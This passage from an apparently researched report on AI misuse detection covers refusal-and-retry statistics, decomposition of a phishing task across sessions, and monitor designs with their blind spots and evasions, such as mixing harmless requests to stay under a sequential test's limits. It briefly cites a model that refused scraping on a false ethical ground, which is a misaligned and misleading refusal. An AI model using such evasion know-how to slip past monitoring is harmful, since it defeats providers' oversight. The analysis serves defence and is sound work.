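Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to an answer, using real conversations from the same two collections as Liu and colleagues. An AI model sorted 3,046 messages that users sent straight after a refusal. Of the non-blank messages, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% tried to get round the refusal with tactics such as role play, manipulation or threats. Those tactics appeared in only 6.5% of messages after a chatbot had complied.

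Most people who continue after a refusal ask again, so a provider that treated this as suspicious would flag most of them. Pressure tactics deserve more attention because they are rarer and serve mainly to get past a refusal. But Kireyev cautions that both collections come from platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, who may try such tactics to see whether they work. The figures also exclude everyone who gave up. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points.

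Another innocent reason to retry a refused prompt is that models choose their words partly at random, so a second try may succeed. In the logs, Kireyev found identical prompts that one model had refused in one conversation and answered in another. Repeating a prompt may work less often now. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested six models four more times on harmless prompts they had refused, and their responses varied for only about 2 to 14% of those prompts, depending on the model.

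None of these log studies recorded what the users wanted. To find out how many of the people who rephrase mean harm, researchers would need a sample of users whom a model had refused, their next messages, and independent evidence of their purpose, such as interviews or confirmed cases of fraud. Without these data, providers can only guess how much more often misusers rephrase than other people do.

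### Purposes that hold and purposes that shift

If added context counts in a user's favour, someone trying to misuse the AI can supply it too. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to look for eleven signs of manipulation in a conversation, including claims of authority and academic pretexts. The student's explanation could count as a clarification in CarryOnBench and as a warning sign in *TRACE*.

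Both treatments are reasonable, because a false explanation can get a user a harmful reply. In CarryOnBench, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply rose for all 14 models when users clarified their purpose. It rose from 7.9% to 12.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9.4% to 65.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B. These users had innocent purposes, but some of the replies would also have helped someone who had made up the same purpose.

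A reviewer therefore learns little from a stated purpose until they compare it with what the user does next. The student says the attack is for two practice machines. Asking why the second machine isn't responding would fit that purpose, but asking how to run the attack unnoticed from a table in a busy café would not, even if the assignment was real. A real research job doesn't settle what someone intends either, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* illustrates.

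It also matters whether a user's stated purpose stays the same after a refusal. Someone who claims to be a nurse after the first refusal, a screenwriter after the second and a police trainer after the third is probably choosing whichever explanation might work. A reviewer should still check what the model said in between, because the model may have caused the change. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a model that refused to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when the real obstacle was that it had no internet access. A user responding to a wrong reason will naturally say something different. People can also have more than one purpose, and a nurse may well be writing a screenplay, so an explanation that contradicts an earlier one counts for more than one that adds to it.

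Providers could get better evidence of intent by having the model ask users a question such as "What are you working on?" People interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) about using AI models for mental health support described feeling insulted and watched when a model took them for a risk, and they wanted a chance to clarify what they meant. The question gives honest users that chance and takes a few seconds to answer. It also makes a misuser give an early explanation that a reviewer can compare with later requests.

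### Probing

A misuser probes to find a request the model will answer, then uses the answer. Innocent people probe because they are curious, test models for a living, or haven't been told where the limits are.

*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) gives an example of unclear limits. In July 2022, Grimm tried DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, for the first time and asked for a crucified pope in the style of the painter Francis Bacon. The system displayed a warning that the request might break the content policy and that further violations might lead to automatic suspension, but it did not name the rule. The policy banned eleven broad categories, including political content and health. Posts on Reddit suggested that users would lose their accounts if they received tens of warnings in as many minutes.

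Grimm complains that users could not learn the limits from the policy and risked a ban if they tested them. The evidence is thin. It comes from one person's experience with a product from 2022 and some forum posts, and it does not show how providers treat probing now. But the reasoning applies to any provider with vague rules, because vague rules make innocent people probe. Probing after a warning that names and explains the rule is stronger evidence of intent than probing after one that does neither.

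What a user does after a request succeeds is often more informative than how many requests they sent. A tester checking whether a model will describe how to pick a lock has their answer once it does and tends to move on to another topic, while a burglar asks about the particular lock they want to open. The distinction isn't perfect, because some researchers also ask follow-up questions to check whether a harmful answer is accurate. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for complying with improper requests, apparently to encourage more of the same. This enthusiasm is ambiguous too, since both testers and misusers have a reason to encourage compliance.

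Sometimes a user's intent can't be determined from the log alone. Among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 78% of non-blank messages after a refusal repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. Kireyev attributed the pattern to persistent users but left open whether they were determined to get an answer or deliberately testing the model.

### A safe harbour for testers

Independent researchers and journalists probe models to find faults that a company has missed or would rather not publicise. Most of what they do looks like misuse, and the companies' terms have often banned it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator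 reproduced copyrighted material, without giving him warnings or reasons. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. In return, researchers must report the flaws they find promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or taking their data. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection in March 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

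Misusers could call themselves researchers, but Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, not on who they say they are. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules would lose it when the company or a court reviewed their conduct afterwards.

That is a good answer for lawsuits, which always come after the conduct in question, but a weaker one for decisions about accounts, which the provider must make while the person is still sending requests. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty, and they suggest two ways to address it. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse through their access. Misusers would then need an institution to vouch for them, but so would freelance journalists. Alternatively, suspended users could appeal to an independent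 reviewer, which is fairer to people without an institution but leaves them locked out until the reviewer decides.

The objection is also weaker if a provider separates refusals from penalties. The provider can refuse to give a researcher instructions for a nerve agent and still leave the account open. A misuser who falsely claims to be a researcher would then get more attempts, but no right to an answer. That is a real drawback, though it seems acceptable for most kinds of misuse. For the few kinds in which one successful answer could lead to many deaths, a provider has good reason to require approval in advance.

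Companies have taken up the legal half more readily than the technical half. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for outside testers to report security flaws, launched a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures and excludes bad-faith work such as extortion. HackerOne also advises companies not to decide on their own whether someone acted in good faith. But companies that adopt the safe harbour agree only not to take legal action, so they could still ban the researcher.

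The rules that Longpre and colleagues set for researchers can help reviewers even where no safe harbour exists. A tester who reported earlier findings to the provider, or wrote to say what they were about to test, has left evidence that a misuser is unlikely to have. The absence of such evidence proves little, since many researchers keep quiet for fear of a ban.

### Escalation

Someone planning misuse may begin with harmless questions, because a direct request would fail, and then advance in small steps. But people also learn by moving from general questions to specific ones, so a history that becomes steadily more specific is normal for anyone interested in a subject.

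Miah and colleagues built this into the training of TRACE. The training data included thousands of attacks and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive topics, many of which built up gradually to their most delicate question. Before choosing how to respond, the model had to write out an innocent and a hostile reading of each conversation and score both for plausibility. Across seven methods of attack, attacks on the trained model succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the same model without the training. The trained model still answered 93.3% of harmless prompts in tests for excessive refusal.

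The direction of the questions matters more than their number. Some lead towards understanding, such as why something works, how people discovered it or what happens to the victim. Others help with carrying out the act, such as questions about exact quantities, suppliers, timing and ways to avoid detection. The novelist's first two questions are about catching a poisoner and misleading a doctor, and a plot needs both. The third is about the lethal dose by body weight, a detail few readers would check.

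That question alone doesn't show that the novelist plans to poison anyone, since many writers care about accuracy in details that readers won't notice. The novelist's response to a partial answer would be better evidence. Suppose the model declines to give a figure and suggests that the killer stir "a few drops" into the tea. That is enough to write the scene. If the user keeps pressing for the number, asks whether it would still work on someone who takes heart medication, and stops mentioning the book, the fictional purpose no longer explains the requests. A reviewer would also want to know whether the victim in the story has started to resemble someone in the user's life.

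Technical work is a hard case for this test because it depends on practical detail. On 23 October 2026 a security researcher who posts as @log4j announced that OpenAI had closed his account for "cyber abuse", along with about $500 in credit. According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), he had been using OpenAI's tools to reverse engineer the software on his own Samsung television, taking it apart to learn how it worked. He had described the project in public two days earlier. OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The apology did not mention reverse engineering, so the connection depends on what the researcher said. But *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* reports that other users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had reported bans since 12 October, and that an OpenAI engineer called the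 blocks "mostly accidental".

A user who asks increasingly detailed questions about a device's software may be someone who breaks into networks or the device's curious owner. Telling them apart requires knowing who owns the device and what the user wants to do with the answers. The chat may not include either detail, in which case the provider should ask the user before closing the account.

### Concealment

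The fraudster's history contains no refusals, no rephrasing and no obvious escalation. The fraudster has split the task into separate requests, a tactic called decomposition, and a small business might need each part. A shop owner could easily ask for a reminder email, a login page and a mailing program within two weeks.

A reviewer who sees all three conversations can check whether the parts fit together and whom they would serve. The shop owner's email and login page both carry the shop's name. The fraudster's email and page both carry a bank's name, and the mailing list is made up of people who never signed up for anything. The fraudster may also have claimed to work in the bank's marketing department in one conversation and to be practising web design in another.

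Users can have innocent reasons for hiding things. They leave out names to protect other people's privacy, keep quiet about an employer's plans, and start new conversations to keep their work tidy. The student might not mention the course because it didn't seem relevant. False statements are much stronger evidence of guilt than omissions, especially when they would make a harmful request look legitimate. The fraudster's claim to work for the bank would do this, and an innocent web designer would have had no reason to make it.

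## Building a record across messages, sessions and accounts

The fraudster in the previous section revealed little in any one conversation, and only someone who read all three could see the scheme. A provider with millions of users cannot pay people to read every history that closely, so its monitors have to extract the relevant details from each conversation and keep them long enough to compare with details from others.

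*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar real case. The attacker who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb. The paper recommends stateful defences, which store each user's past requests and the model's replies and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

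### What a monitor reads and how often it scores

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe every monitor by three choices. The view is the part of the record it reads, such as the latest message or the whole conversation. The cadence is how often it gives a score, for example after every message or only after the model's replies. The score, from 1 to 10 in their tests, measures how suspicious the interaction looks at that point. The monitor raises a flag the first time the score reaches the provider's threshold. To follow a user across conversations, the provider must also decide what the monitor carries from one conversation to the next.

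Monitoring more of the history at once takes more compute. In a conversation of 100 messages, each 200 tokens long, a monitor that reads each message once processes 20,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after every message processes just over a million.

A provider can avoid some of this cost by reading the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier that scores these at every token. They set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, and it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, compared with 72.7% for an AI model that read the text. It slowed the main model's output by only 0.6% but needed an extra chip. A monitor this fast can interrupt a reply partway through. But it reads only what the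 model is processing at that moment, so the provider still needs a separate record to connect one week's conversation with the next.

### Four designs

| Design | What the monitor reads | What it carries into the next conversation | What it finds in the fraudster's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | The latest message | Nothing | Ordinary requests |
| Whole conversation | Everything so far in this conversation | Nothing | Three ordinary conversations |
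| Compressed history | A limited number of messages from many conversations, chosen as the most suspicious | Those messages | The fraud, if the selection includes enough of its parts |
| Inventory | What the model produced in each conversation | A list of what the user has obtained | Most of the parts of a phishing kit |

A monitor may detect misuse more accurately from a compressed record of a user's history than from every conversation in full. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested an AI model on 54 invented histories. Of these, 26 contained an attack, 14 contained ordinary work and 14 contained legitimate work that resembled an attack. When the model read each session separately, it caught all 26 attacks but also flagged 9 of the 14 look-alikes. With the full log, it caught 23 attacks and flagged 7 look-alikes. With a compressed history of at most 50 entries,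 it caught 25 attacks and flagged 3 look-alikes.

The full log never took up more than 15% of the text the model could read at once, so the model had not run out of room. Azarafrooz attributes the result to harmless material diluting the signs of an attack. The compressed history also left out much of the routine material that had made honest work look suspicious. These numbers are small, so the difference between 7 and 3 false alarms out of 14 could be chance. All three ways of reading caught fewer attacks once Azarafrooz adapted the attacks to avoid detection.

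### How an inventory works

Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman propose and test the inventory design in *Magnet* (August 2026). Experts first list the capabilities that would help someone carry out each kind of attack. A capability is something the user can take away and combine with other things; a login form that captures passwords is one example. After each conversation, an AI model reads only what the assistant produced and marks each listed capability 1 if the assistant supplied it and 0 if it did not.

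Magnet then merges the rows for each user with an operation called bitwise OR, which gives a 1 wherever any of the rows has a 1. With an invented list of four capabilities, the fraudster's record would look like this:

| | Email template | Login form | Sending program | Hosting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second conversation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third conversation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
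| Merged inventory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fraudster now has three of the four parts. Magnet flags a user whose inventory covers at least a chosen fraction of any attack, so a 75% threshold would flag the fraudster and show the reviewer which three parts they had. Ten more drafts of the email would leave the inventory unchanged, because merging a 1 with another 1 still gives 1, and so would a hundred conversations about recipes, because they would add only zeros.

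Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. They built the attacks themselves and mixed them with real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that were right, and recall is the share of attacks it flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
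| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history (20 messages) | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% (implied by the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 other scenarios. On that split, Magnet caught 126 attacks with 6 false positives, the compressed history caught 121 with 7, and the session-by-session detector caught 75 with 3. Magnet caught about five more attacks than the compressed history, which caught about 46 more than the session-by-session detector, so keeping a record across sessions made a much larger difference than the method used to keep it.

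The test covered only phishing and firebombs. Magnet also relies on experts to anticipate each attack, so a new kind of scheme would match nothing they had defined.

### Capability against intent

Isak and Dressman argue that a provider should track capability because it is harder to disguise than intent. A user can easily state a false purpose in a prompt. But a user who wants a working login form from the model has to get the model to write one, and the form is then in the record whatever reason they gave.

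Honest professionals accumulate capabilities too. The shop owner from the previous section has exactly the same ones as the fraudster, and a security tester would accumulate far more than either, and faster. The scenarios in *Magnet* do not test this problem well, because few people in a general sample of ChatGPT conversations do such work every day. *Magnet*'s precision could be much lower among the customers of a cybersecurity firm.

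Isak and Dressman accept that intent still matters, and they recommend keeping it as a separate signal that each organisation can weigh for itself. That suits a provider choosing a penalty. A reviewer can use the inventory to decide which accounts to open and what to look for, but then has to find out what the parts were for.

An inventory also omits requests that the model refused, which bear on intent. If a user asked for an attack tool fifty times and the model always refused, the inventory would be empty, even though each request may have been an attempt at misuse. A provider needs a second record for refused requests. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends that providers also track sudden changes in the kind of request, such as a move from general questions to running code or accessing sensitive data.

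Magnet's entries never expire either. This is useful against a patient misuser, but a developer who uses a model every day for five years will accumulate many components without planning to combine them. Dating each entry would at least let a reviewer see whether the parts of a supposed attack accumulated over two weeks or several years.

### When the flag comes

Flagging misuse is less useful after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues used an AI model to generate about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, then tested 17 monitor configurations on them. Some transcripts contained decomposition, and others contained prompt injection, in which a third party hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys it.

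They first measured how well the monitors separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones, using AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injection. One that judged the content of the conversation did about as well on decomposition but reached only 0.52 on injection.

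In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Even when a monitor correctly flags an agent's action as harmful, the provider should therefore check who gave the instruction before adding the action to the user's record.

The researchers then checked when each monitor first raised a flag. They counted that flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and when it carried out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent agreed at message 25 to send a phishing email and sent the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so a first flag between those messages counted.

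By this measure the monitors did much worse. The best one on decomposition flagged 93% of harmful transcripts at some point, but at most 50% at the right time. Another flagged 96%, but at most 17% at the right time. These figures are inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

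Nearly all of the badly timed flags came too early. Of the 21 that were reviewed, many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and one came before the transcript contained anything harmful.

An early flag can be useful because it lets the provider review the account before any harm occurs. But it is weak grounds for a penalty, just as buying matches is not enough to prove attempted arson. The provider could make the model more cautious and wait to see what the user does next. A reviewer who opens the case later should also read the messages after the flagged one, since they may contain the evidence that settles what the user intended.

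The benchmark also includes transcripts that match a harmful one up to a point where the model refuses. When the refusal came at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these transcripts with most of the AI models tested. Pramod and colleagues count those flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful, but the user had made the same requests as in the harmful version. If the monitor's job is to find users who attempt misuse, many of those flags are correct. Before a provider can measure how often its monitor is wrong, it has to decide whether it wants to detect harmful actions by the agent or attempted misuse by the user.

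### Why a 10% false-positive budget is too high

Pramod and colleagues let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. They note that earlier research on AI agents that might be untrustworthy allowed for human review of only 2%. Either rate may be reasonable for comparing monitors in a laboratory, but both are too high for a service with a mass audience.

If a provider handles a million harmless conversations a day, a 10% false-positive rate would produce 100,000 false flags. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day. Because misuse is rare, nearly all the flagged conversations they read would be innocent.

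Keeping a record makes false flags a bigger problem, because each conversation gives an honest user another chance of getting one. If errors were independent, a false-flag rate of about 10% per conversation would leave 88% of honest users with at least one flag after 20 conversations, while a rate of 0.1% would leave 2%. Real errors are not independent, since the same novelist or security tester will set off the same monitor repeatedly. Fewer honest users would therefore be flagged, but some would have many flags, which would look like persistent misuse.

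The benchmark could not show whether a monitor reaches a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It has 583 harmless transcripts for decomposition, so the expected number of false flags at that rate is less than one. Some monitors could not keep their false-positive rate within 10%. The one that scored 0.52 on injection gave its highest score to 63% of harmless transcripts, so its false-positive rate could not be lower than that.

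### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI trained a model to write these notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It may later try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but doesn't specify how long.

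The notes help when an ordinary request follows a worrying one. If a user writes one evening about wanting to hurt a former colleague and asks the next day how to find someone's home address, the first message makes the second more worrying. In OpenAI's tests on separate conversations like these, the model's rate of safe replies improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 52% improvement could be from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%.

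OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy matters little for the only use OpenAI describes, which is adjusting how carefully ChatGPT replies. But if a provider relied on a note to ban someone, a small mistake about who said what, or about whether a threat came from a character in a story, could change the outcome. A reviewer should therefore use the note to find the original conversation and judge that instead.

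### What longer memory costs in privacy

A provider can compare only the conversations it has kept, and most of what it keeps comes from people who have done nothing wrong. They tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Stored conversations can leak, staff can read them, and prosecutors can demand them.

Chat records are commonly kept for up to 30 days. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse by developers for up to that long. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, it may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, although the user chose not to save it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that deleted chats are removed within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. A month of records is enough to connect the fraudster's three conversations, but not the parts of a plan spread over six months.

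Providers have tried to protect privacy by limiting who can read the text. When Anthropic began holding business customers' data for its strongest models, it let only a small group of approved reviewers open conversations and recorded each access in a log the reviewers could not alter. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that goes further, called Private Safety Processing. Automated monitors look for patterns across a customer's interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of a problem. The text stays on the customer's systems or is encrypted with keys the customer controls.

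This protects privacy well but makes intent harder to judge. OpenAI may decide on a penalty from the signal alone, and "cyber misuse, high severity" could describe either a criminal or a bank testing its own defences. The customer can share the text to appeal. Until the customer has had that chance, the provider has grounds for a temporary restriction but hardly for a permanent ban.

According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), this protection is only for eligible business and developer customers, and data settings stay the same for people on free and personal paid plans. Those people are also the least likely to have a lawyer or an account manager who can correct a mistake.

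To limit what it stores about each person, a provider could keep the short passage behind each inventory entry only for the most serious kinds of harm, and delete both passage and entry on a fixed date unless a person has confirmed the misuse. This is a better compromise than deleting all the text after 30 days and keeping only the inventory. A row of ones and zeros reveals much less than a year of conversations, but a bare 1 under "chemical synthesis instructions" is still sensitive, and neither a reviewer nor the user could check whether it was right. The test in *Magnet* supports being selective, since longer memory helped with attacks that users had spread over several sessions. Longer memory adds very little for the many kinds of misuse that are plain within one conversation.

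### Linking accounts

Someone who expects a ban can open another account. The attacker in the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada had another ChatGPT account besides the one OpenAI had banned. Anthropic says that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several accounts, which it gives as a reason to store data long enough to compare them.

Isak and Dressman tested only people who used a single account. For people with several accounts, they suggest linking the accounts through payment cards, device fingerprints (combinations of hardware and software details that tend to identify a machine), login tokens or IP addresses, but they leave open which of these would work reliably.

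Each of these signals can also link accounts that belong to different people. A family may share a card, a library computer has hundreds of users, and thousands of students may reach the internet through one university address. Checking identity documents ties an account to a person much more firmly, but it forces honest users to submit sensitive documents, excludes people who have none, and can be passed with someone else's identity.

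Mistaken links are especially harmful when the provider merges inventories of what users have asked for. Suppose one employee of a small company asks for a login page and another, on the same account, asks for a mailing program. The merged record makes it look as if one person wanted both. The same error occurs if a provider links two strangers' accounts because they used the same laptop.

How much a link between accounts should count therefore depends on what the provider wants to use it for. A shared card or device is a good reason to look at two accounts together, but carrying a strike from one to the other should require several independent signals or a sign in the conversations themselves, such as the second account continuing an unfinished task from the first.

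A long record can also help to clear a user. If an accountant suddenly switches language, connects from another country and asks for malware, a thief has probably taken over the account. Anthropic notes that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without watching for such abnormal behaviour.

### Cheap pseudonyms and new accounts

Some accounts cannot be linked to any history, so a provider must decide how to treat them. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled mathematically what happens when anyone can discard a bad reputation by changing their name.

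In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Each player can look up what the other has done under their current name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, the players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, this stops working, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer and find people willing to cooperate. The players can restore cooperation by making newcomers pay their dues, which means that established players may cheat them at first. Changing names then costs more than cheating gains. The average payoff per round, ignoring mistakes, is

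1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each round, this comes to about 0.95, a loss of roughly 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes or malicious players, no stable arrangement does significantly better. As long as new names are free, some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable, even though most of them have done nothing wrong.

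A provider's equivalent is to give new accounts lower limits or more cautious AI models, and relax these restrictions as a harmless history builds up. The comparison is loose, because a provider sets and enforces its own rules, while the players in the model have only each other. The model also relies on people wanting to keep a good reputation, which does little to deter someone who needs one dangerous answer and will never come back. For most other misuse, though, having to start again with a new account is a real deterrent. And because the restrictions apply to every new account, they don't single anyone out as a suspect.

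Friedman and Resnick next consider charging for accounts instead. They show that a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats can shut out poorer players, and that even the best fee may fail to deter the wealthiest. A monthly subscription has the same weakness, since a criminal group can easily afford a price that excludes a student in a poor country.

Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once for a given service. An intermediary checks who the person is and confirms that they haven't had one before. It then signs the new identifier without seeing it, like someone signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The service learns that this is the person's only such account, but not their name.

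Such identifiers would give a provider most of the benefit of identity checks without requiring it to store passports. But they would also make wrongful bans harder to escape. Today, someone who is wrongly banned can often open another account. This makes bans less effective, but it also limits the harm when the provider makes a mistake. If each person could get only one identifier in their lifetime, a wrongly banned user would depend entirely on the provider to admit its mistake.

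## From signals to a probability that the user means harm

A provider's record of an account may show that the user reworded a refused request, asked for exact settings or named a device. None of these signals proves bad intent, so someone has to judge from all of them how likely the user is to mean harm. People tend to overestimate that chance because they forget how rare misuse is. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, shows how to factor in that rarity.

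### A worked example

The calculation needs two kinds of number. The base rate is the share of all users who are misusing the model in a given way. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears among misusers than among other users. The rule is simplest in odds, which here means the number of misusers for each other user, so that odds of 1 to 4 are a probability of 20%:

odds after a signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

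The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 10 million users, and 1,000 of them use its model to break into other people's devices. Its monitors look for three signals. The percentages in each row apply to the users who remain from the row above.

| Signal | Misusers who show it | Other users who show it | Likelihood ratio | Misusers remaining | Others remaining | Chance that a remaining user is a misuser |
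|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Rewording after a refusal | 80% | 2% | 40 | 800 | 199,980 | 0.4% |
| Operational detail | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 28.6% |
| A named target | 50% | 1% | 50 | 200 | 10 | 95% |

Even with a likelihood ratio of 40, rewording alone leaves about 250 innocent users for every misuser, because the provider started with almost 10,000. A user probably means harm only when all three signals are present.

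By then the provider has missed 800 of the 1,000 misusers: 200 who never reworded a refused request, another 400 who never asked for operational detail, and 200 who never named a target. Careful misusers are probably overrepresented among the 800. The fraudster from the earlier sections would have been missed at the first step because the model never refused their requests. If the provider acted before anyone named a target, it would catch 400 misusers and affect 1,000 innocent people.

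Detectors that do well in the laboratory can also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one with an AUC of 0.879, set to catch 80% of attacks. With attacks in 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of cases, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives a less extreme example, in which 8 of every 100 queries are malicious and 44% of the flagged queries are malicious. A detector that caught 90% of malicious queries and flagged 10% of the others would give that result.

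### When signals share a cause

The router user from the first section reworded a refused question, asked for settings and named a router. According to the table, there is a 95% chance they mean harm, but someone locked out of their own router could easily have sent the same messages. The multiplication is correct, so the problem must be in the rates.

A provider might measure each signal separately across all its users, find that 0.5% of innocent users ask for operational detail, and use that figure in the second step. Innocent users who have reworded a request are probably more likely than others to ask for such detail, but this calculation assumes they are not. A person who has lost a password, or who tests networks for a living, has the same innocent reason to do all three things, so the second and third signals add much less evidence than the table implies.

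Suppose that 5% of the innocent users who have reworded a request also ask for operational detail. Then 9,999 innocent users remain alongside the 400 misusers, and the chance that a remaining user is a misuser is 3.8% instead of 28.6%. The final probability, for users who also name a target, falls from 95% to 67% if the share of remaining innocent users who name one stays at 1%, and to 29% if that share is also 5%.

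Signals can overlap among misusers too, which would make the combination stronger evidence, so the provider has to measure how often they overlap in each group. If it has too few cases, it can treat overlapping signals as one. The same applies to two monitors that read the same message, since both may have reacted to a single alarming word.

### When to wait, act or clear

A user's history grows with every message, so the provider also has to decide when it has seen enough. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a rule for this kind of decision. The tester multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations so far and compares the result with two limits. Above the upper limit the tester accepts the suspicion, below the lower limit the tester rejects it, and in between the tester waits for another observation. The limits depend on two error rates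 chosen in advance:

upper limit = β / α

lower limit = (1 − β) / (1 − α)

Here α is the highest acceptable chance of suspecting an innocent source, and β is the lowest acceptable chance of catching a guilty one. With α at 1% and β at 99%, the limits are 99 and 1/99.

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applies the rule to a form of probing in which attackers try many addresses on a network to find weak machines. Most of their attempts fail because they don't know which addresses are in use. The paper assumes that 80% of an innocent computer's connection attempts succeed but only 20% of an attacker's do, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4. The program waits after three failures in a row, when the ratio is 64, and flags the computer after a fourth, when the ratio is 256. It clears the computer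 after four successes in a row.

The program caught attackers after an average of four or five attempts. If the attackers had better information and succeeded 40% of the time, the expected number of attempts would rise from 5.4 to 11.8. A provider should likewise expect to take longer to catch a misuser who behaves much like other users.

Wald's limits do not account for the base rate. That mattered little at one of the two sites that Jung and colleagues studied, where known or suspected attackers made up about two thirds of the outside computers. In the worked example, though, a ratio of 99 would mean only a 1% chance that the user is a misuser. Reaching 95% takes a ratio of about 190,000, because the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. A provider that borrows the test therefore has to set the upper limit based on its own base rate. Choosing a penalty for each level of confidence is a separate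 decision.

Clearing a user is harder than flagging one. The program stopped assessing a computer once it had reached a decision. That is reasonable for one day's traffic, but a user who is harmless in March may commit fraud in June. Someone misusing the system can also manipulate the total. Jung and colleagues point out that an attacker who alternated failed and successful connections would never reach either limit. The equivalent in a chat would be mixing harmless requests in with harmful ones.

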